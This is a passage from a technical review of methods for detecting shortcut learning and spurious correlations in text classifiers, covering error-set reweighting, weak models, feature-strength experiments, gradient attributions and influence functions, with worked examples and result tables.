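The evidence of bias weakened in all three datasets but disappeared only in QNLI, where it had been weak from the start. Smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were still clearly biased on all three, so knowledge from pretraining can't fully explain the bias.

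The middle column suggests one cause. Balancing single words made pairs of adjacent words more lopsided, as expected from Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument, and a model can recover the old correlation from the pairs. Serrano and colleagues also point out that giving examples more weight does not make them more varied. If only 13 examples combine "nobody" with a label other than contradiction, the model still trains on only those 13, however heavily they are weighted.

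Editing texts by hand can add that variety, but only with the right kind of edits. Gardner and colleagues examined edited examples that Gardner and a larger team had written in 2020 for two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the edits changed the answer a little under half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly correlated with an answer. In the IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited texts had as many words correlated with a label as the originals. Someone who turns a positive review into a negative one will replace "amazing" with "awful", so both words still appear with their usual labels.

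The p-values in Serrano and colleagues' experiment depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the bias, so they don't measure how much the remaining bias lowers accuracy. The test also assumes that usual and unusual examples are equally difficult. In SNLI, "favorite" usually goes with neutral, because a photo caption seldom reveals what anyone prefers. The few exceptions may be odd or badly labelled, so even a model without word bias could get them wrong more often.

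## How training and errors reveal the features a classifier has learned

A developer who has no list of features to count can look at a classifier's mistakes instead. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should include unusually many *minority examples*, which are the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

Most error-based methods are designed to repair classifiers, so papers usually report worst-group accuracy after retraining. But each method must first find the minority examples, and that step works as a detector.

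### Mistakes on the training data

The simplest version comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. They train a classifier $\hat f$ for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and collect every training example that it still misclassifies:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\hat f(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

Then they train a second classifier in which each of these examples counts $\lambda$ times:

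$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y)$$

The first run has to stop early, because a large network would eventually memorise the exceptions and leave $E$ empty.

The method does not use group labels for the training data, but Liu and colleagues had them, so they could check what the error set contained. For MNLI, they used the six groups from Sagawa and colleagues. In the table, enrichment is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data.

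| MNLI group | Enrichment | Accuracy of an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with negation | 2.2 | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 77.0% |
| Entailment, with negation | 1.14 | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 81.8% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, with negation | 0.19 | 94.5% |

One would expect this pattern from a classifier that ties negation to contradiction, but it would be hard to find by reading the errors. The error set contained 67.1% of the neutral pairs with negation, yet these pairs made up only 2.2% of it, compared with 1.0% of the training data. (These figures imply that the error set held roughly 30% of all training examples.) The signal was clearer on CivilComments, where the error set contained 96.9% of the worst group, which made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the error set.

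Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% on MNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. The CivilComments gain is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels works about as well.

A group can also be common in the error set for reasons other than a shortcut. In the bird photographs, waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data, although the water background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds.

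The method also requires someone to know the spurious feature in advance. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and $\lambda$ by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. As few as 119 labelled photographs were enough for the tuning, so little labelling is needed once the feature is known.

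### Deliberately weak models

Training a small network can serve the same purpose as stopping training early. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (*Learning from others' mistakes*, 2020) trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it correctly classified 99.8% of the pairs that fit the word-matching rule and 0.4% of those that break it, so it had learned something very close to the rule.

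They then took 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence and sorted them by hand. In 46% of them, it wrongly predicted contradiction, and nearly all of these had a negation word in the hypothesis. In 51%, it wrongly predicted entailment, and most of these shared at least five words between premise and hypothesis.

This list is much more readable than the error set of Just Train Twice, probably because the confidence requirement removes examples that are merely hard. Somebody still has to work out what the examples have in common. Sanh and colleagues were looking for two biases that others had already described. They also noticed, but did not follow up, a new pattern in which words such as "dull" and "boring" in the hypothesis often went with a prediction of contradiction.

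In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a full-sized BERT on very little data. They first tested this approach with a planted shortcut, a number in front of the hypothesis that usually encoded the label. Early in training, BERT was right on every test example where the number matched the label and on almost none where it didn't. But an early snapshot gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing. Training for three epochs on just 2,000 examples produced a model that relied on the number and made confident predictions.

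The main model trains with each example weighted by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that this weak model gives to the example's correct label. This weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, compared with 69.2% using a weak model designed around word overlap. The general-purpose weak model had apparently learned most of the same bias, even though researchers hadn't specified word overlap in advance.

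### Clusters in the first epochs

A list of errors doesn't show differences among the examples that a classifier gets right. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) instead group the examples of each class by the classifier's raw outputs after one or two epochs. Examples on which the classifier's confidence is rising quickly fall into one cluster, and those on which it is rising more slowly fall into another.

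They prove that this can work for a network with two layers. At the start of training, the influence of the core feature (the one the task is about) and of a spurious feature on the output for class $c$ grow in proportion to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the magnitudes of the core and spurious features in the input, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $n_c$ is the number in class $c$. The other two counts are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and an actor's name occurs in 900 of the positive ones and 100 of the negative ones. The name's net count is 900 − 100 = 800, compared with 1,000 for the core feature, so the name's influence grows faster if its squared magnitude is more than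 1.25 times that of the core feature.

Yang and colleagues tested the method only on images. One dataset was a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, that had no known spurious correlation. In the clusters with the most misclassified pictures, they saw many frogs misclassified as insects and found that the classifier associated green leaves with insects. Their clusters recovered 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice and 85.4% for GEORGE, a method that clusters a network's internal activations after training.

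People came up with the name "green leaf" by looking at the pictures. They can quickly see a shared background in a page of thumbnails. To find what a cluster of several thousand comments has in common, someone would have to read them or run word counts, and word counts could miss a shared style.

### When the shortcut is not learned first

All these methods assume that the classifier learns the shortcut earlier or more easily than the intended feature. They also need enough examples where the shortcut fails and the classifier makes a mistake.

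*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which the assumption holds in a simplified network:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For $\alpha=0.9$, the spurious feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to be learned first, the same figure as in the actor example. For $\alpha=0.6$, it has to be five times as strong. A spurious feature that is only mildly correlated with the label is therefore learned first only if it is far easier to learn than the core feature.

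*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that ordinary training favours a shortcut in one simplified setting, but calls it tenuous to assume that this holds in general. If the intended feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, a weak model will learn the intended feature. Its confident errors will then mostly be difficult or mislabelled examples, and upweighting them would teach the main model noise.

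Very strong shortcuts cause the opposite problem by leaving few errors to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted a shortcut in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, by writing negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training sentences contained the shortcut, the first stage of Just Train Twice, run on Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 1B, found 7 errors among 10,000 examples. The retrained model scored 67.9% on unaltered sentences, slightly less than the 69.6% from ordinary training.

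For word overlap in MNLI, the first stage found 92 errors and retraining gained 1.4 points. Singh trained the first stage for two epochs and fixed $\lambda$ at 5, so stopping earlier and tuning more might have worked better. But if a pretrained model can fit nearly all the exceptions within two epochs, there is little time to catch them.

### Which of two features a model learns

In August 2026, researchers measured how easily a language model learns different features when the data give it no reason to prefer one. They used 37 features of text, including a planted word, capital letters, formal register, medical topics and lying. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on texts that had both or neither, then tested it on texts that had only one. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose would then have to label Spanish prose and English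 code. They also trained on the reverse pairing, which in this example is English code against Spanish prose. They could build 663 pairs of features, which gave 1,326 comparisons.

The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers either fine-tuned it, which means training all its parameters further, or trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. For features $A$ and $B$, they measured the log-odds that the classifier's answer follows $A$ rather than $B$, averaged over the two kinds of test text. This margin $\Delta(A,B)$ turned out to be close to a difference between two fixed numbers:

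$$\Delta(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

Each feature has one *feature strength* $s$, which stays the same whichever feature it is paired with. To test the formula, the researchers computed the strengths without one pair and then predicted that pair's margin. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in margins for fine-tuning and 85% for probes ($R^2$). They identified the winner in 92.4% and 96.5% of pairs, respectively.

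For probes there is a simple reason for this. Suppose that feature $A$ shifts the average activation by a vector $a$ in one direction or the other, and that $B$ does the same with a vector $b$. The probe learns the direction $a+b$, which separates the two training classes. On a text with $A$ but not $B$, its score is

$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2$$

if the baseline is set to zero. Strength is then the squared size of the shift, like the squared magnitudes in Yang and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning follows this explanation less closely, and the two rankings agree only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63). A probe is therefore a poor stand-in for a fine-tuned classifier when one wants to know which shortcut it will take.

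Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and harmfulness were among the weakest. One classifier was fine-tuned on emotional passages that made false claims and unemotional passages that were accurate. It then gave an unemotional passage the same label as the accurate ones, even though every sentence in it was false.

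These results support the shared assumption for tasks like lie detection, where almost any spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. For a task like recognising Spanish, the model would usually rely on the intended feature. However, the experiment measured which feature the model relied on after training, not which it learned first. The features were also perfectly correlated in the training data, so an error-based detector would have had no exceptions to find in any of the 1,326 contests.

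The researchers also added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other correctly in 69% of cases, but mostly not when the weaker feature was a behaviour such as lying. Finding the minority examples and giving them more weight may therefore not be enough when one feature is much stronger than the other.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards that feature, but hardly affected a probe. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, this worked well even when the intended feature was lying. This matters for detection because a weak model trained without the feature named in its prompt could make mistakes that the main model, trained with it named, would not.

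The features' strengths don't always predict which one a classifier will learn. When two features were nearly equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label. Reversing a correlation also sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned. For example, it learned a text's mood when the correlation ran in one direction, and how confident the text sounded when it ran in the other.

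The researchers acknowledge that AI systems ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they are about 80% confident in the overall story. Their biggest worry is the passages, most of which a language model wrote.

### Whether larger models escape

Which features are easy to learn also depends on the model. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues planted seven kinds of shortcut in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, online comments labelled by emotion, and beer reviews. In the Yelp data, for instance, "honestly" never appeared in one-star reviews, and its frequency rose in steps to 100% in five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. For the emotion and beer datasets, the table shows how much macro F1, a score that weights all labels equally,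 dropped from the first test set to the second. A model that ignored the shortcut would show a drop close to zero.

| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions: the word "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions: any of 15 synonyms of it | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Emotions: a country or a city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Emotions: formal or casual register | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
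| Emotions: Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Beer: which other aspect the review mentions | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

The larger models of that time were usually less affected than BERT. They nearly ignored the country or city but remained vulnerable to style. Larger models were not always more robust, though. With "honestly" in the Yelp reviews, Llama 2 13B dropped by 56.2 points, while the 7B version dropped by 4.2 and BERT by 31.0. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may also be better at picking up subtle shortcuts.

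AFR infers which examples belong to minority groups from a first model's predictions, then gives those examples more weight. It reduced BERT's drop in only about half of the twelve cases, often by very little.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability $P(y\mid x)$ of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how likely a text is under each label and picks the label that maximises $P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$. Earlier studies, mostly on images, suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, perhaps because they have to model the whole input.

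Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the reverse for text. They had a language model rewrite most positive SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training sentences followed this pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. They also report overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which is inconsistent with a test set that has randomly assigned styles and four groups of roughly equal size, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

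On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for the discriminative BERT and 32.8% for the generative GPT-2. The two models differ in more than their training objective, but small networks of nearly equal size showed the same pattern on artificial data. Kasa and colleagues argue that a generative classifier has to model every regularity that goes with a label, including the spurious ones, while a discriminative classifier can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

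Putting the label after the text, so that GPT-2 predicts it as the next word, raised worst-group accuracy to 40.6%. Classifiers can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same dataset, and make different errors, depending on how they use their input. A weak model is more reliable for diagnosing another model if both work in the same way.

### Detecting shortcuts from gradients

An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, use gradients to flag examples that teach a shortcut, even if the model gets them right. Their ShortcutScore for an example $s$ is

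$$S(s)=\alpha\max(0,\tau_A-A(s))+\beta\max(0,R(s)-\tau_R)$$

$A(s)$ is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set without the shortcut. $R(s)$ is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer rather than from the written reasoning before it. The score is high when an example moves the parameters in a direction that doesn't help on the validation set, or teaches the model mainly what to answer. The thresholds $\tau_A$ and $\tau_R$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters.

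Cao and colleagues tested it with a 3.2-million-parameter model on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether $a+b\ge 10$, but 70% of the training examples followed the rule $a\ge 5$. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of shortcut examples found. The full method scored 0.64, while flagging every example on which the model was more than 90% confident scored 0.69. Both scores are unimpressive, since flagging everything would score 0.82 if the shortcut examples are the 70% that follow the wrong rule.

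A version that only reweighted the examples, without also altering their gradients, had a detection F1 of 0.85. On test examples that contradict the shortcut, its accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 87.9% for the full method, 19.0% for Just Train Twice and 19.4% for ordinary training. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right examples.

The score would also be hard to use on an ordinary text classifier. A model that outputs only a label writes no reasoning, so $R(s)$ equals 1 for every example. That leaves $A(s)$, which requires a validation set free of the shortcut, and such a set is hard to assemble without knowing what the shortcut is.

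## Word highlights and influential training examples

An *attribution* is a score for how much one word of the input, or one training example, contributed to a prediction. It can be computed for correct predictions as well as mistakes, so it may reveal a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. Word attributions are usually shown as highlights over the text, with stronger colours for higher scores.

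### Four ways to score words

A neural classifier turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding, $\mathbf{x}_i$. It uses the embeddings to compute a raw score $f$ for a label, called the logit, and converts the logit into a probability.

Suppose a classifier embeds each word as two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and each word adds $2a-b^2$ to the score for "positive". If "Spielberg" is $(1,1)$ and "disappoints" is $(0,2)$, the sentence "Spielberg disappoints" scores $1-4=-3$, so the classifier labels it negative. The director's name still raises the score by 1, which is relevant to someone looking for shortcuts.

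The *gradient* $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f$ measures how fast the score changes with each number in the embedding. Here it is $(2,-2b)$, which gives $(2,-2)$ for "Spielberg" and $(2,-4)$ for "disappoints". To get a single number per word, one can take the L2 norm (the vector's length), which gives 2.8 and 4.5, or the mean, which gives 0 and −1. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show which label a word supports.

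*Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

$$s_i=\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$$

This gives $2\cdot 1-2\cdot 1=0$ for the name and $2\cdot 0-4\cdot 2=-8$ for the verb.

*Integrated gradients* addresses the problem that gradients can shrink almost to zero once a classifier is very sure of its answer. The method starts from a baseline $\mathbf{b}$ that stands for missing information, moves to the real text in $m$ steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

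$$s_i=(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{b}_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}f\!\left(\mathbf{b}+\tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right)$$

With a baseline of zeros and many steps, the words get 1 and −4, exactly what each adds to the score. The baseline can also be the embedding of a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. If that embedding is $(0,1)$, the words get 2 and −3 instead.

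*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It hides random subsets of the words, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model

$$g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Versions closer to the original text count more in the fit, and the weights $w_i$ are the attributions. With the same mask token, the sentence scores −3 in full, −5 without the name, 0 without the verb and −2 without either. Weights of 2 and −3 fit all four.

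| Method | "Spielberg" | "disappoints" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient, mean | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −8 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 2 | −3 |
| LIME, mask token | 2 | −3 |

The verb ranks first in all six rows, but the rows differ on whether the name matters at all. The same happens with real classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies all four methods to a BERT classifier on one film-review sentence. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

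### A test with planted shortcuts

To find out which highlights to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut made of nonsense tokens:

- *Single token*: one of two tokens is present, and it determines the label.
- *Token in context*: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

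The first is a word bias and the other two are pattern biases. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary with the same title, illustrate the ordered pair with "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the sentence stays positive.

The researchers sampled texts from a dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, set the labels accordingly and added the modified texts to the original data, making it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative alone. They used three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network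 that reads text token by token, on each dataset.

Two checks, made before any attributions were scored, showed that the models used the shortcuts. On a test set where every text contained the shortcut, models trained on the mixed data had to label almost every text correctly, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same test set, and all of them scored 50%. Together, the checks show that the planted tokens were both sufficient and necessary for the right answer. On ordinary test texts, the models with shortcuts lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a normal accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

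Let $G(x)$ be the $k$ shortcut tokens in text $x$, and $T_r(x)$ the $r$ tokens with the highest attributions. The two measures, averaged over the test set $D$, are

$$\text{precision@}k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

$$\text{mean rank}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r: G(x)\subseteq T_r(x)\}$$

Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that are part of the shortcut. The rank is how far down the list a person must read to see the whole shortcut. If a method always ranks one token of a pair first and the other 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its mean rank is 40.

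The table gives precision for one good configuration of each method, in the order SST-2 / IMDB / Toxicity.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
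| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient L2 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

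For BERT, the plain gradient norm beat the more elaborate methods on nearly every pattern and matched the best of them on single tokens. For the LSTM, it was usually the worst of the four methods. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

LIME found single tokens almost perfectly in both models, but it often missed one of the tokens in a two-token shortcut. To find the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB from BERT's highlights, a reader would have to go through an average of 2 ranked tokens with the gradient norm, 97 with LIME, 110 with integrated gradients and 214 with gradient times input. A reader would be unlikely to find the pattern with any of the last three methods.

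### Settings that change the answer

The results depended on details that papers often leave to a footnote. All of these comparisons are for BERT:

| Change of setting | Data and shortcut | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: L2 norm to mean | SST-2, single token | 0.99 → 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients: zero to mask baseline | IMDB, single token | 0.59 → 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients: mask to padding baseline | IMDB, single token | 0.99 → 0.28 |
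| Integrated gradients: logit to probability | Toxicity, single token | 0.69 → 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients: 100 to 1,000 steps | SST-2, ordered pair | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| LIME: 100 to 3,000 altered texts | Toxicity, single token | 0.67 → 1.00 |
| LIME: unknown-word to mask token | SST-2, token in context | 0.88 → 0.62 |

Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm moves the gradient method from first place to near the bottom, presumably because positive and negative components cancel, as they did for "Spielberg". No baseline for integrated gradients was best everywhere. Padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length) scored 0.79 on the single-token shortcut in SST-2, better than the mask token's 0.71, but failed on IMDB. Without a planted shortcut to check against, a user can't tell whether a method found nothing because its settings are bad or because the classifier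 has no shortcuts.

The ranking needs some caution because each score comes from one training run and the nonsense tokens always determined the label, which real shortcuts rarely do. Ordinary words that predict the label less reliably may be harder to find. For a BERT classifier with a suspected word or phrase, the gradient norm is still a sensible first choice, and it takes little compute.

### Biases without a word to highlight

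Even perfect highlights only show which words mattered. Suppose a classifier predicts entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Highlighting those words doesn't reveal that the repetition mattered, and in HANS every word of the hypothesis is repeated. If a classifier penalises long or formal reviews, the highlights may fall on almost any word. The reader has to guess the rule and can easily see one that isn't there. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based shortcuts partly because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

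Length is probably the worst case for attribution. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which studies programs that grade learners' speech, notes that length reaches such a model only indirectly, through attention over the sequence and the encoding of positions. No input feature represents length, so there is nothing to remove or penalise by attribution. The paper instead computes the word count separately and correlates it with the predicted grade. Ravuru and Srivastava likewise use explicit rules and edits to handle overlap and hypothesis length in MNLI.

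Highlights can also be compared across many texts at once. Ebert and colleagues represent each text as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. They fill in the gradient norms of the text's five highest-scoring tokens and set the other entries to zero, then group similar vectors with a standard clustering algorithm. Texts that a classifier labels for the same superficial reason should fall in the same cluster, even if they have little else in common.

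In a test on SST-2 with planted two-token rules, one of three clusters contained all 227 texts with a rule and nothing else. When the researchers used word counts (PMI) instead of attributions, the cluster that caught nearly all of these texts was 78% other material. On real IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative, one of five clusters had the top tokens "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These were the numerical ratings:

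| Representation of the reviews | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of each word | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| BERT's own summary vector | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient norms of the top five tokens | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of reviews in the cluster that have a rating, and recall is the share of the 245 reviews with ratings that are in the cluster. Most of the half that the cluster missed had at most one digit among their top five tokens, so the attributions hadn't highlighted the rating in those reviews. Integrated gradients did poorly at this task.

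Clustering also found a group of non-toxic Wikipedia comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and made up more than 1% of the test set. This pattern is close to a layout bias, but specific words still identify it. Aggregating word highlights helps people see patterns like this one, but it helps much less with properties such as length or formality, because a cluster of long or formal reviews would have no shared top tokens.

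### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Another approach is to show the reader whole training examples instead of highlighted words. If a classifier learned to rely on overlap, the examples it learned this from should all contain overlap, whatever their vocabulary.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool for this from robust statistics into machine learning. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. The calculation has three steps:

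1. Compute $g_i$, the gradient of training example $i$'s loss with respect to the model's parameters.
2. Estimate how the parameters would move if that example counted slightly more. The movement is proportional to $-H^{-1}g_i$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.
3. Multiply by $g_t$, the gradient of the loss for the prediction to be explained, and reverse the sign.

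The influence of example $i$ on the prediction is then

$$I_i=g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A positive value means that the example supports the prediction, so removing it should make the model less confident. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ gives the gradient similarity $g_t\cdot g_i$, which takes less compute to calculate and is high if training on either text would change the parameters in similar directions. An even simpler method retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are closest to that of the text in question.

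The theory behind influence functions assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. BERT satisfies neither condition, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, checked the estimates by retraining. When they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on a prediction, BERT's confidence in it fell by 6.0 percentage points on SST-2 and 11.6 on MNLI. Removing a random 10% changed it by −1.7 and +0.1 points. The estimates therefore carry information, but this experiment tested large groups of examples, not the ranking within them. The estimates were also slow to compute, taking about ten minutes per prediction on a graphics card of the time, with 10,000 training examples and two thirds of BERT's layers frozen.

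Han and colleagues then looked at a HANS pair. BERT correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction had the premise "Inverse price caps" and the hypothesis "Inward caps on price". Its topic and grammar are different, but its premise and hypothesis also share words. The same was true of the other most influential pairs, including those that counted against the prediction.

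To measure this, they fitted a curve with the overlap of each training pair as a quadratic function of its influence. A large positive coefficient on the squared term means that overlap is concentrated among the most influential pairs, supporting or opposing. The average coefficients, in thousandths, were:

| Test pairs | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | |
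| Ordinary MNLI | 0.65 | |
| HANS entailments, original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on overlap much more in HANS than in natural text, and that overlap and negation compete when both occur. But training examples may rank as influential only because they resemble the text being explained. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so a method that retrieved similar pairs would produce much the same curve whether or not the model relied on overlap. The nearly identical coefficients for the two predictions fit this explanation at least as well. Han and colleagues themselves say that finding an artefact among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

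Han and colleagues also compared influence with word attributions. The two agreed for sentiment, where deleting the word that most supported a prediction changed the list of influential examples more than deleting a word of middling importance or one that counted against the prediction. For inference, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list more. They take this to mean that highlights suit sentiment better than inference. But they scored words by gradient times input, which later did badly for BERT in the planted-shortcut test, so part of the disagreement may come from that choice.

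*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) attributes predictions to stages of training instead of single examples. It divides training into ten stages and estimates each stage's effect on a spurious feature, such as the identity groups in CivilComments. Retraining without the stages that most strengthened the feature made the model less likely to predict it. The method can show when in training a model picks up a bias, but researchers have to specify the feature first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares families of attribution methods for language models and warns that a single family may give an incomplete view of the data's influence.

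### Highlighting words inside the training examples

Someone given a list of influential reviews still has to work out what made them influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed highlighting the words responsible. The most direct version takes the gradient of the influence with respect to the training example's embeddings, $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i}I$. Other versions first retrieve influential or similar examples, then apply an ordinary word attribution method to them. To find single words, a program then counts how often each token ranks highest across many retrieved examples, while finding abstract patterns requires a person to read the highlighted examples. In both cases, the last step is to alter some texts and check that the predictions change.

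They tested this on two known shortcuts. In the IMDB reviews, they checked whether a rating was among the top five tokens. In HANS, they checked whether the top word in the retrieved training pair appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Method | IMDB ratings | HANS overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | not applicable |
| Influence only | 0% | 32.0% |
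| Influence + gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |

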